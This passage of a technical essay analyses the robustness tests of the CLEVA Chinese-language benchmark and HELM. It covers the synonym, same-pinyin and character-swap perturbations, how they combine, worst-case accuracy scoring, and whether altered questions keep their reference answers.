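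Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 to work step by step raised its score across all the languages from 20 to 62 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 30 to 42 percent, while the small Qwen-3-8B did slightly worse. Reasoning doesn't reliably help with swaps in ordinary questions, either. In the English tests by Zhu and colleagues, letter swaps lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points without extended reasoning and by 8.7 points with it.

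OrderProbe is much harder than a single swap in a sentence, because its four-character expressions come without context and only 6 of the 23 possible wrong orders result from swapping one pair. Kang and colleagues found that models often explained an expression's meaning correctly but failed to restore its order. A model usually needs only the meaning to answer a question about a perturbed text, so a low score on OrderProbe doesn't predict a large loss on CLEVA.

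Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether models that read images copy misspelled text faithfully. They shuffled the inner letters of English and Korean words, keeping the first and last in place. They did not do this for Chinese, noting that the language has no marked word boundaries. A segmenter would solve only part of the problem, because most Chinese words have no inner characters to shuffle. According to the dictionary figures that Gu, Zhou and colleagues cite, 72 percent have just two characters.

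### A swap that leaves the answer alone

Swapping any two characters in a text is a poor choice for a test that assumes the answer stays the same. In a long text, most such swaps have the same effect as replacing two characters with unrelated ones, and a program has no simple way to recognise the few that reverse a relation or move a number. Swapping adjacent characters without regard to word boundaries is safer, but it can still turn 很不好 ("very bad") into 不很好 ("not very good").

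The best candidate is a swap of neighbouring characters within one word. This requires a word segmenter, which CLEVA already has. If the segmenter wrongly finds 新手 ("novice") in 新手机 ("new phone"), the swap produces 手新机 and crosses the real word boundary between 新 and 手机.

The program should then look up the result in a large dictionary and reject it if it is a word, as Kang and colleagues did when they removed expressions that have a second valid order. It should also check whether either character now forms a word with the one next to it. Numbers and names need separate protection, because 王明华 and 王华明 could be two different people even if neither name is in the dictionary. In longer words, swapping the last two characters is less disruptive than swapping the first two.

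Words that appear in the reference answer should stay as they are, and so should the options in a multiple-choice question. Clouâtre and colleagues left out questions whose answer is a phrase copied from the text, because the program would have scrambled the answer too.

These restrictions leave little to swap in short questions. In 我想买一部新手机, the only word with more than one character is 手机, and swapping it gives 机手, a word for someone who operates farm machinery. A reader would probably still guess "phone", but the dictionary check rejects the swap, so the sentence stays unchanged. 公司资金雄厚 has three suitable words, but at a rate of 0.05 per word, the sentence changes only 14 percent of the time. Altering half of such sentences would require a rate of about 0.2.

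## Combining the perturbations and scoring the result

CLEVA applies its three perturbations one after another to the same text, producing a single altered question. This saves money because each question takes two queries, one clean and one altered, instead of the four needed to test each perturbation separately. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives a similar reason for combining its English perturbations. However, a wrong answer doesn't show which change caused it, and the changes can also interfere with each other.

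### The order of the steps

If the synonym and same-pinyin steps both select 手机 ("phone") in 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new phone"), the result depends on which step runs first.

| Order | After the first step | After the second step | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, then same pinyin | 我想买一部新移动电话 | 我想买一部新移动电话 | I want to buy a new mobile telephone |
| Same pinyin, then synonym | 我想买一部新收集 | 我想买一部新采集 | I want to buy a new "gather" |

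If the synonym step runs first, it replaces 手机 ("phone") with 移动电话. A four-syllable word is unlikely to share its pinyin with another, so the same-pinyin step leaves the sentence correct. If the same-pinyin step runs first, it changes 手机 to 收集 ("collect"), which the synonym step then replaces with 采集 (cǎijí, "gather"). This is a good synonym for 收集 but sounds nothing like 手机, so a reader can no longer recover "phone" by sounding out the typo.

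Each word has a 1.5 percent chance (0.3 × 0.05) of being selected by both steps. A 20-word question has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one such word.

A later step may also have to segment text that an earlier step has damaged. If a swap turns 公司资金雄厚 ("the company has ample funds") into 公司资雄金厚, the segmenter can no longer find 资金 ("funds") or 雄厚 ("ample"). It will probably treat the last four characters as separate words, and the synonym step could then replace 金 with 黄金 ("gold"). Swapping the two characters back would then no longer restore the original sentence. If the synonym step had run first, it might have replaced 雄厚 with 充足 ("sufficient"), which is a correct substitution.

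Li and colleagues list synonyms first, same-pinyin substitution second and swaps last. This order avoids both problems, but they don't state that the program follows it. Stanford CRFM lists same-pinyin substitution before synonyms for the Chinese mix in HELM, but that list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show the order in which the steps run either. It is safer to segment the clean text once, keep those word boundaries for every step and change each word at most once.

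### How much of a question changes

The table shows the average number of changes in a question of 20 words and 30 characters if every word has a substitute and the swap rate applies to each character. The second assumption is the most plausible reading of CLEVA's description.

| Perturbation | Calculation | Average number | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 20 × 0.3 | 6 words | 0.08% |
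| Same pinyin | 20 × 0.05 | 1 word | 36% |
| Character swap | 30 × 0.05 | 1.5 swaps | 21% |

If half of the 20 words have one character and half have two, the three steps together affect between eight and nine words. A swap can damage two words, but some words receive more than one change. Synonyms account for 6 of the 8.5 changes, so the combined score depends heavily on the quality of the synonym dictionary.

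These averages are upper limits because some words have no substitute. The same is true of the English recipe. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* warns that the recipe's actual misspelling rate is below the stated 0.1 because many words have no listed misspelling.

A rate can also mean two different things. Zhu and colleagues define it as the share of words that the program alters, so a rate of 0.05 means one word in a 20-word question. CLEVA defines it as the chance of altering each word, applied to each word separately. At the same rate, this also alters an average of one word per 20-word question, but 36 percent of those questions get no same-pinyin typo, 38 percent get one and 26 percent get two or more.

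### What a combined score hides

Different perturbations can affect the same model very differently. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested synonyms, swaps of nearby words and misspellings separately on 1,000 English questions. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the answers. The table shows how much the average score of Llama2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, fell at each perturbation rate.

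| Perturbation | 10% of the text | 20% | 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 4.7% | 12.1% | 21.5% |
| Word swap | −0.3% (a slight gain) | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Synonym | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

A single score for all three would have hidden that misspellings did nearly all the damage. But the misspellings were severe. At the highest rate, one example turns "meaning" into "cmemaningc".

*Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) found the opposite pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, synonyms lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 points, while typos lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4. The program replaced every token with a synonym, regardless of context. This much higher replacement rate is a likely reason for the larger effect, though the two studies also differ in models, questions and scoring. CLEVA's synonym rate of 0.3 is close to the highest rate that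 Wang and colleagues used, so its synonyms might do little harm if they are equally good. HELM's example with 底 and 人士 gives some reason to doubt that they are.

### The published recipe and the HELM release

The Chinese mix in HELM differs from the recipe in the CLEVA paper, and both differ from HELM's English mix.

| Change | CLEVA paper | Chinese mix in HELM | English mix in HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
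| Synonyms | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| Typos | Same pinyin, 0.05 | Same pinyin, 0.05 | Common misspellings, 0.1 |
| Character swaps | Any two characters, 0.05 | None | None |
| Other changes | None | None | Lower case, contractions, spacing |

The documentation probably omits the character swap because the code does too. Stanford CRFM describes each program's settings in the form that the code uses, and the Chinese mix has only two components. The page also describes the other Chinese perturbations individually, including those for names, gender terms and Cantonese, and none of them swaps characters.

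Without swaps, a 20-word question averages 7 changes instead of 8.5. About 36 percent of these questions contain only synonym changes, compared with 8 percent under the full recipe. HELM's version is therefore milder and arguably fairer, since swapping any two characters is the hardest of the three perturbations to justify. But a robustness score from HELM is not a reproduction of one from the CLEVA paper, even though both carry CLEVA's name.

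Li and colleagues' published comparison of HELM and their own platform covers ordinary task scores, not robustness scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.95 percent on fact checking in HELM and 45.28 on the platform. On translation into Chinese, it scored 60.48 and 59.23. Li and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to slightly different model versions and to random seeds, which changed the worked examples in the prompt. A difference of about one point between robustness scores from the two systems could have the same causes.

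### Why Chinese and English scores are not comparable

HELM's English mix mostly changes how words look. Only the misspellings affect individual words at random, and a 20-word question averages at most two of them. The Chinese mix replaces up to six words with synonyms and one with a word that has an unrelated meaning.

A model that loses 4 points on the English test and 8 on the Chinese one is not necessarily less robust in Chinese, because the Chinese test may be harder and the underlying questions are different. A fair comparison would need translations of the same questions, with similar kinds of changes and similar numbers of changes actually made. Typos would still be difficult to match, because only the Chinese ones usually produce real words.

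Even the English recipe varies slightly between sources. The HELM paper replaces each space with one to three spaces, while Stanford CRFM's documentation allows zero to three, which can merge neighbouring words.

### Worst-case accuracy

HELM takes the model's worst result on any version of a question and then averages these results over all questions:

Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

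Here n is the number of questions, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its reference answer and Tⱼ(xᵢ) is one version of that question. The function m scores a single answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With this scoring, a question counts as correct only if the model answers every version correctly.

HELM always counts the clean text as one of the versions, so worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues follow HELM's definition but do not mention the clean text explicitly. If they had left it out of the scoring, a model could score higher on robustness than on accuracy by doing better on the altered questions.

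Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in a clean and an altered version.

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 6 | 2 |
| Clean version wrong | 1 | 1 |

The model gets 80 percent of the clean questions right and 70 percent of the altered ones, an average of 75 percent. Its worst-case accuracy is 60 percent, because it answers both versions correctly for only six of the ten questions. Worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from the 80 and 70 percent figures alone, since it could be as low as 50 percent or as high as 70, depending on how much the correct answers overlap.

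Average accuracy can rise even when many right answers become wrong. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested whether models write correct checks for a chip design after its code is rewritten without changing its behaviour. One type of rewrite raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite from 53.9 to 63.7 percent because 60 wrong answers became right, but it also made 31 right answers wrong. These figures imply that the model had about 159 of 295 answers right at first and kept 128 of them, which gives a worst-case accuracy of 43 percent.

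### Accuracy and stability in one number

With one altered version, worst-case accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stay correct after the perturbation. In the ten-question example, this is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Because the score combines accuracy with stability, a model can score higher than another even if its answers are much less stable. A model with 90 percent accuracy that loses a fifth of its correct answers scores 72 percent, while one with 60 percent accuracy that loses only a twentieth scores 57 percent.

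Rankings by worst-case accuracy thus tend to resemble rankings by ordinary accuracy, especially when the models differ widely in ability. Ranking by the change in score can give a different order. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) ranked models by the average size of the change, whether up or down, and found that the order differed substantially from the ranking by raw performance. The Hermes models did well on the original problems, but irrelevant, plausible-looking alternatives in the text lowered the 70-billion-parameter version's score by 0.126 and the 405-billion version's by 0.208. For Qwen3-30B, the average change across all the rewordings was below 0.05.

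A change in score is also misleading on its own, because a model that always guesses badly shows no change. Readers can calculate either measure if the evaluator publishes the four counts in the ten-question table.

Some tasks have no per-question score. According to Stanford CRFM's *Metrics*, HELM computes CLEVA's translation score, BLEU, over the whole test set. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference translations. HELM calculates it separately for each perturbation, so there is no worst result per sentence to average. Taking the lower of the two whole-set scores would be a different measure, which would give 70 percent instead of 60 in the ten-question example.

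### More versions, lower scores

Worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall as an evaluator adds versions, since each one gives the model another chance to fail. The table compares three imaginary models that each get 90 percent of answers right on every version. The first makes its mistakes independently from version to version. The second always answers the same 80 percent of questions correctly and gets the rest right half of the time. The third fails on the same questions every time.

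| Versions, including the clean text | Independent mistakes | 80% always right, 20% half the time | Same mistakes every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% | 90% |

Real models probably resemble the middle column more than the other two, with some questions that they nearly always get right and others that they might get right or wrong. The table also shows that scores based on different numbers of versions are not comparable, because 81 percent could mean independent mistakes over two versions or fairly stable answers over five.

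Li and colleagues don't state how many altered versions of each question they made, but their totals suggest one for robustness and one for each of their four fairness perturbations. With the clean version, that makes six versions of each question. Multiplying six by their 370,000 questions and their average of 3.95 prompt templates (different ways of wording the task) gives about 8.8 million queries, close to their own total of about 9 million.

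The templates also add versions. CLEVA reports the average, spread and extremes of a model's results across its templates. If an evaluator instead took the worst result over four templates and two versions of the question, a model would have eight chances to fail, and the model with independent mistakes would score 43 percent.

All the calculations in the table can also be done on unperturbed text. If a model's answers vary between runs, even submitting the clean text twice can lower its worst-case accuracy. An evaluator should therefore measure this variation by repeating the clean questions. The baseline setting in *perturber*, which returns the text unchanged, could be used for this.

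More altered versions still reduce the effect of chance. The evaluator can pair each altered version with the clean text, calculate a two-version score for each pair and average the scores. Unlike taking the worst result over all versions, this doesn't make the test harder as more versions are added.

### Seeds, prompts and reference answers

An evaluator needs to report the random seed as well as the steps, their order, the rates and the number of versions. The seed starts the random number generator, so the same program with the same seed and dictionaries produces the same altered text. *perturber* returns the seed with each output. Models being compared should all receive the same altered questions, since one seed may put a typo in an important word and another in a minor one. If the seed also selects the worked examples in the prompt, changing it changes both the altered questions and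 the examples.

It also matters which parts of the prompt the program alters. A standard CLEVA prompt consists of an instruction, five worked examples with answers and the test question. If each question has 20 words, altering only the test question introduces up to six synonyms on average, while altering the example questions too introduces up to 36. The additional changes do not necessarily make the test harder. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* altered the test question in one experiment and a varying share of the examples in another, and concluded that altered examples make models more robust. The altered examples may lead the model to expect errors.

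Li and colleagues describe a perturbation as a change to a test instance, which consists of the question's text and its reference answers. This suggests that the instruction and the template are not perturbed, but the description does not specify whether multiple-choice options change.

Test programs sometimes deliberately change the reference answer along with the prompt. HELM's lower-case step changes both, so that a difference in capitals doesn't count as an error. Its fairness tests also change pronouns in both, such as "he" to "she". CLEVA's fairness tests convert both from simplified to traditional characters. The descriptions of CLEVA's synonym and same-pinyin steps don't mention changing the reference, which matters for tasks where the answer has to match it exactly.

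HELM users also need to state which setting they chose. The setting cleva_robustness runs only the robustness perturbations, cleva_fairness runs only the fairness ones, and cleva runs both.

Finally, an evaluator can publish the altered questions. The paper on *perturber* prints twelve cases in which a perturbation turned a right answer into a wrong one, each with the altered question and the model's answers before and after. Readers can then judge whether the alteration was reasonable and whether the new answer was really wrong.

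### CLEVA's results from 2023

The CLEVA paper covers 23 models, all from 2023 or earlier. It compares them by mean win rate, the chance that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. Li and colleagues report that the robustness ranking was roughly the same as the accuracy ranking, except for LLaMA, an early open model from Meta that was not trained to follow instructions. They do not explain why LLaMA differed.

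They also report that robustness and fairness scores followed the same pattern across tasks as accuracy but were somewhat lower. Sentiment analysis and opinion mining, in which the model has to name what a text describes, were among the tasks most sensitive to the changes, though some altered texts may no longer have supported the reference answer. This finding also covers the fairness tests, so the three robustness perturbations may not have caused all of the sensitivity.

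It is unclear how many models these results cover. A figure caption says that robustness and fairness tests are expensive and that "we only evaluate ChatGPT and Claude-instant". Taken literally, this contradicts the remark about LLaMA, and two models would hardly be enough for a ranking. The caption may refer only to the seven models with limited access, most of which charge for each query. The robustness ranking would then cover ChatGPT, Claude-instant and up to 16 open models, including LLaMA. Nothing in the paper confirms this reading.

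The similarity between the two rankings is weak evidence that better models are more stable, because worst-case accuracy includes ordinary accuracy. Small differences in rank are also unreliable. Li and colleagues tested the models on 6.43 percent of their data and chose the sample sizes to give at least a 70 percent chance of ranking any two models correctly. A win rate doesn't show how many points a model lost.

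Few people outside the project seem to have used CLEVA's three-part recipe since then, although HELM still includes the two-part version. Newer tests of Chinese text use other perturbations and often report them separately. *Calling the Bluff*, the 2026 paper on detecting harmful dialogue, gives separate results for pinyin in Latin letters, similar-looking or similar-sounding characters, deleted characters and words translated into English. Its detector's F1 score fell by 0.0043 whether 30 or 50 percent of the tokens were translated, which a combined score would not have shown.

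## Whether the perturbed text keeps its meaning and its answer

CLEVA scores answers to altered questions against the original reference answers. Replacing 手机 ("phone") with 收集 ("collect") changes the literal meaning of a sentence, although Li and colleagues call their perturbations "semantics-preserving", which would justify reusing the answers. The reference answer can still be right, because changing a question's meaning doesn't always change its answer.

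### Four properties of an altered question

An altered question may keep the original's meaning, keep its correct answer, read as natural Chinese, or be recoverable, meaning that a fluent reader can tell from the altered text alone what the original meant. Each example below has some of these properties but not all.

| Change | Question | Same meaning | Same answer | Natural | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
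| 买 → 购买 ("buy" → "purchase") in 我想买一部新手机 | How do you write the sentence in pinyin? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 失望 → 绝望 ("disappointed" → "in despair") in a phone review | Is the review positive or negative? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 手机 → 收集 ("phone" → "collect") in 我想买一部新手机 | What does the speaker want to buy? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 牛奶 → 奶牛 ("milk" → "dairy cow") in 我想买牛奶 | What does the speaker want to buy? | No | No | Yes | No |

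In the first example, the correct pinyin changes from mǎi to gòumǎi, although the meaning stays the same. In the second, nobody could tell from the perturbed text that the reviewer was merely disappointed, but the review is negative in both versions.

The third example keeps its answer only if the task is to work out what the writer meant. Taken literally, "I want to buy a new collect" has no sensible answer. A chatbot should usually look for the intended meaning, but a program that transcribes documents should not.

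A test is fair only if the answer stays the same. The original text has to be recoverable only when the literal text no longer gives that answer, as with 收集. The question doesn't have to sound natural, but a model's failure on an unnatural question is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

### The argument behind a robustness score

An evaluator who blames a model for a wrong answer to an altered question relies on the following argument.

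1. The reference answer is still right.
2. A competent reader would still find it.
3. So if the model no longer gives it, the model is at fault.

The first premise fails whenever a perturbation changes the correct answer. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of adversarial examples in English, includes a review in which "enthusiastic" replaced "amateurish", turning a negative opinion into a positive one. Such cases are common in adversarial searches. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), human judges found that the paper's own method kept the correct label in 59 percent of cases and the best rival method in 50 percent. An ordinary paraphrasing model always kept it but fooled the classifier much less often. People also find it hard to fool a classifier without changing the answer. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial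 Examples for Text Classification* (2021), workers recruited online replaced words by hand, and only 58 percent of their texts that fooled the classifier still expressed the original sentiment.

Random tests probably produce fewer damaging changes than tests that search for them. Flawed questions still matter in a comparison where every model receives the same ones, because they lower scores most for models that interpret the wording precisely.

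Suppose that altering 100 questions changes the correct answer to 10 of them, but the answer key stays the same. Two models each get 90 of the original questions right, including 9 of those 10. The first model interprets every altered question correctly. It keeps its 81 right answers on the other 90 questions, but its new answers to the 10 are marked wrong, so its worst-case accuracy is 81 percent. The second model loses five of its 81 right answers but repeats its old answers to the 10, so it scores 85 percent.

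The second premise can fail even when the writer's intention hasn't changed. If someone types 我喜欢收集 instead of 我喜欢手机 ("I like phones"), the sentence means "I like collecting", and no reader would suspect a typo, even though the same substitution was easy to undo after "buy a new".

An evaluator can reply that people cope well with many kinds of damaged text. In *HotFlip* (2017), which changed single characters in English texts, the median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49 to 85.71 percent. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), human accuracy was 2 percent lower on 100 English film reviews with replaced words than on the originals. Chinese readers could also name the original words in the eye-tracking sentences with swapped characters. However, none of these experiments combined synonyms, typos and swaps as CLEVA does. Many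 Chinese characters are also words, and *HotFlip* warns that changing words is much more likely to alter the meaning than changing a few letters.

Even if the perturbed text keeps its meaning and its answer, a failed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the text. The answer may have changed by chance, or it may be reasonable but in the wrong form. A chatbot that replies "Did you mean 手机?" has understood the typo, but a program that looks for an exact match will mark the reply wrong. Reading a sample of the failed answers would reveal such cases.

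### Four kinds of substitution in Chinese

The most direct evidence on Chinese comes from *Expanding Scope*, the 2023 paper by Liu, Cai and Qi that adapts English adversarial attacks. The three researchers compared four kinds of substitution:

- words with similar HowNet definitions, taking the five closest
- words suggested by XLM-RoBERTa, a masked language model that can propose words of several characters
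- characters with the same toneless pinyin, such as 四 (sì, "four") for 死 (sǐ, "die")
- characters that look alike because they share a component, such as 投 ("throw") for 没 ("not")

A fifth attack tried all four on each word. The program first estimated how much each word mattered by hiding it and measuring the drop in the classifier's confidence. It then replaced words in order of importance until the classifier changed its answer. It skipped stopwords and never changed the same word twice.

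In half of the runs, the program also checked how similar the altered text was to the original. A sentence encoder model represented each text as a list of numbers, and the program rejected any change that brought the cosine similarity of the two lists down to 0.9 or below. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

The targets were a BERT model that classified shopping reviews as positive or negative and a RoBERTa model that classified news by topic. The paper calls the RoBERTa model an entailment model, but its labels are topics such as sports and culture. Both models were about 90 percent accurate on unaltered text. The researchers attacked 500 texts per dataset with each method, skipping those the model already got wrong. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

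| Substitution | Reviews, no filter | Reviews, with filter | News, no filter | News, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.20% | 56.49% | 74.94% | 75.00% |
| Masked model | 53.67% | 48.03% | 75.40% | 75.79% |
| Same pinyin | 74.14% | 49.57% | 86.21% | 86.21% |
| Similar appearance | 43.21% | 31.02% | 60.23% | 59.81% |
| All four | 96.00% | 87.50% | 98.16% | 98.02% |

Four volunteers then rated 30 filtered examples per attack on a scale from 1 to 5. Their "consistency" rating measures whether the original label still fits the altered text, which can be true even if some of the meaning has changed.

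| Substitution | Consistency, reviews | Fluency, reviews | Consistency, news | Fluency, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 2.94 | 2.69 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Masked model | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Same pinyin | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Similar appearance | 3.75 | 3.31 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| All four | 3.13 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

The typos kept the answer better than the supposed synonyms did. In the filtered attacks on reviews, the same-pinyin method altered 38 percent of the text, compared with 5 percent of words in CLEVA, and the volunteers still thought the labels fitted. The researchers explain that a homophone changes how a word looks but not what a person understands by it. This supports using same-pinyin substitution to test sentiment and topic, where a reader needs only the general meaning, but it is weaker support for using it in questions about exact facts.

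Four raters and 30 examples are a small sample, and the paper doesn't report how closely the raters agreed. It also doesn't say whether they saw the original text first, which would make typos easier to undo. The 1.5-point difference between homophones and HowNet is probably real, but the smaller differences may not be.

Some of the alterations change the correct answer. In a hotel review, the masked model changed 没有Wi-Fi ("there is no Wi-Fi") to 使用Wi-Fi ("use Wi-Fi"). This removes a complaint, though the paper's English translation of the altered review still reads "There is no WiFi". In a sports headline, the same method changed the "Volvo China Open" to the "Volvo China Show", and RoBERTa reasonably reclassified the headline as entertainment.

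In other failures, the text keeps its meaning but the classifier labels it wrongly. In one review, the customer begins with 不好 ("not good"), complains of a pungent smell and ends by saying that delivery was slow. After the attack, the review begins with 部好 ("department good"), and the word for "pungent" contains a typo. BERT's prediction switched from 99 percent negative to 89 percent positive. A person would recognise 部 as a typo for 不, and even someone who didn't would see that the customer was complaining about the delivery.

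### Bad substitutions among the failures

The volunteers' low HowNet ratings apply to the synonyms the search selected, not to HowNet synonyms in general. According to the researchers, most models can handle common synonyms, so a successful attack often depends on a distant or unusual one. The search therefore selects the worst substitutes in the list, and a random draw should produce better sentences on average.

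Random tests have a milder version of the same problem, because flawed questions are more common among a model's failures than in the test as a whole. Suppose a model answered 100 questions correctly before they were altered, and the changes gave 5 of them a new correct answer. If the model is now marked wrong on 90 percent of those 5 flawed questions and 5 percent of the 95 sound ones, it will have on average 4.5 failures on flawed questions and 4.75 on sound ones. Nearly half of the apparent failures would then be errors in the test. An evaluator who checks only a random sample of questions could easily miss this, so it is worth also checking the questions that models got wrong.

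### The same change in different tasks

A perturbation matters more when the answer depends on only a few words. Sentiment is often easy to preserve because a review may express it several times. In an example from CLEVA, a customer hears a squeaking noise in a new phone, is not satisfied (不满意) and doubts that the phone is genuine. Changing 不 ("not") to 部 leaves the other two complaints intact. If a review consists only of 不好 ("not good"), a single typo can remove the evidence for the label.

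A perturbation is more likely to change the correct answer when the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. CLEVA's example is the pair 你的火气大吗 and 你火气大不大, which both ask whether someone has a bad temper. If a same-pinyin substitution changes 火气 ("temper") in the first sentence to 火器 ("firearm"), also pronounced huǒqì, that sentence asks whether someone's firearm is big. The reference answer is still "yes, they mean the same", but "no" is at least as defensible because the task is to notice differences in meaning.

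Wang found signs of this sensitivity in *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, using pairs of Chinese questions that people had labelled as matching or not. A program replaced, inserted, swapped and deleted words at random, and each altered pair kept its old label. Wang trained three small neural networks with and without the altered pairs. Adding them lowered average accuracy from 59.6 to 58.9 percent when there were only 5,000 original pairs, but raised it from 73.8 to 75.9 percent with all 238,766. Results on English question pairs were similar.

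Wang attributes this to some altered pairs that no longer matched, which misled the networks until they had enough correct examples to compensate. In sentiment tasks, by contrast, an ungrammatical sentence can keep its label as long as a few key words survive. The experiment concerns training rather than testing, so it doesn't show how many pairs changed their correct label. But a test has no extra correct examples to compensate for wrong labels, so each one directly affects the score.

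The perturbations are most clearly unsuited to converting Chinese text to pinyin, because they can change the correct answer. CLEVA tests conversion in both directions and scores it with BLEU, which it also uses for translation. If the program changes 手机 to 收集, the accurate transcription becomes shōu jí, but the reference still has shǒu jī. A model that corrects the typo therefore scores higher than one that accurately transcribes the altered text. Synonym substitution causes a larger mismatch, because it can change the syllables as well as the tones. When the task is to convert pinyin to Chinese characters, the input contains no Chinese words to replace.

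The reference answers for this task can also be wrong. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the reference spells the particle 的 as dí. The character is pronounced that way in some words, but here it should be de. A model that answers correctly would lose credit even on the unperturbed text.

Other tasks contain little or nothing for the program to change. CLEVA's bracket-matching puzzles and its sums written in digits have no Chinese words in the question itself. If the program does not change the instructions, the altered version is identical to the clean one, and any difference in a model's answers comes from chance.

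### CLEVA's opinion-mining result

Li and colleagues don't explain why opinion mining and sentiment analysis were among the tasks most sensitive to perturbation. The scoring method probably explains part of the sensitivity in opinion mining, because what the model names must match the reference exactly.

Their example is a sentence about the 2004 romance film *The Notebook*, whose Chinese title, 恋恋笔记本, is the correct answer. If the synonym perturbation replaces 笔记本 ("notebook") with 记事本 ("memo book"), the title in the sentence becomes 恋恋记事本. A model that copies this title has done what the task requires, but its answer doesn't match the reference. To match it, the model would have to recognise the film and restore the real title, which tests its knowledge of cinema more than its reading.

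This kind of damage could be frequent. The sentence has 23 Chinese characters, five of them in the title. If each character has a 5 percent chance of being swapped with another chosen at random, the title is damaged about 37 percent of the time. If the synonym dictionary also has an entry for 笔记本, the chance that a swap or a substitution damages the title rises to 56 percent. A model that copied perfectly would then get more than half of questions like this one wrong. HELM's version of the recipe has no swaps, so with the same dictionary entry the figure would be about 30 percent.

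This explanation assumes the program leaves the reference answer unchanged, as the published description of the recipe suggests. The fairness tests that replace Chinese names could have the same problem, because the thing described may be a person.

An evaluator could test the explanation by searching each altered sentence for the reference answer and removing the questions where it no longer appears, because exact matching scores those unfairly. If models lose much less accuracy on the remaining questions, the scoring largely explains the result. The explanation can't cover sentiment analysis, where the model only chooses between "positive" and "negative". The loss there is more likely to come from damage to the few words that carry the opinion.

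### Protected words and automatic filters

The simplest remedy is to extend the protection suggested for character swaps to the other perturbations. The program would leave numbers, names, negations and words from the reference answer unchanged. A general stopword list is not enough. The program in *Expanding Scope* protected words such as "I" and "but" and still replaced 不 and 没有. The drawback is that protection makes the test easier. People also mistype negations and names, and a model's handling of those errors may matter more than its handling of a typo in "very".

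Similarity thresholds are less reliable. The filter in *Expanding Scope* reduced the success rate of the HowNet attack on reviews by about 25 percentage points, but the examples that passed it still averaged only 2.94 for consistency. On news, the filter barely changed success rates, even though some of the attacks altered about half of the text. The volunteers rated no unfiltered examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter improved the text. Part of the problem is that the encoder compares whole texts, so the similarity score may barely change when removing a single 不 from a long review reverses a statement.

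Comparing each original word with its replacement can help. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) examines attacks that take the first 48 or 50 suggestions from a masked language model. It concludes that taking these suggestions doesn't work without an additional limit on how different the two words may be. However, even a strict limit would not identify which words the answer depends on.

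Fluency filters choose the version of a sentence that looks most like ordinary text. Wang (2021), in *Linguistic Knowledge in Data Augmentation for Natural Language Processing*, built one from the frequencies of word sequences in 654 million words of Chinese questions and answers. To test it, Wang gave a program a fake synonym dictionary that listed each word's "synonyms" as the word itself and three random words. Choosing at random, the program restored the original sentence 22 percent of the time after one replacement and 2 percent after three. With the filter, those rates rose to 88 and 64 percent. The filter also restored more sentences after random word swaps. For a single swap, the rate was 69 percent with the filter and 9 percent without it.

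These results show that the filter can reject words that don't belong in a sentence, but not that it can choose between two words that both belong, such as 买 ("buy") and 卖 ("sell") in the sentence about the phone. With same-pinyin typos, a fluency filter would favour substitutes that hide the error, as would choosing homophones with low self-information.

### Checks by human readers

People can judge whether the answer stays the same, but their judgments depend on what they are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask only whether two texts are similar. It recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and accepting an attack only if the average is at least 4. When *BERT is Robust!* asked people directly about meaning, they tended to disagree that the new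 words preserved it, contrary to what the papers proposing the attacks had suggested.

For a robustness test, it is more useful to check whether the reference answer is still correct than whether the text keeps its full meaning. *TCAB* did this for 5,581 altered English texts, each labelled by five people. It notes that altered texts keep their labels more often than their full meanings. For example, "good" and "dependable", the pair in Stanford CRFM's English synonym example, describe a film differently but are both favourable.

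Human judgements also need a control, because people sometimes disagree about unaltered text. According to Wang, the annotators of the Chinese question pairs were inconsistent about 15 percent of the time. Without a control, an evaluator may blame a perturbation for disagreements that the original text would also have produced. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* included one by having its judges rate the similarity of identical texts as well. According to the 2024 study of label-preserving attacks, rates also vary widely between papers because their instructions, datasets and judges' strictness differ. The study's figures of 59 and 50 percent are therefore better for comparing the two methods than for estimating how often attacks in general change the answer.

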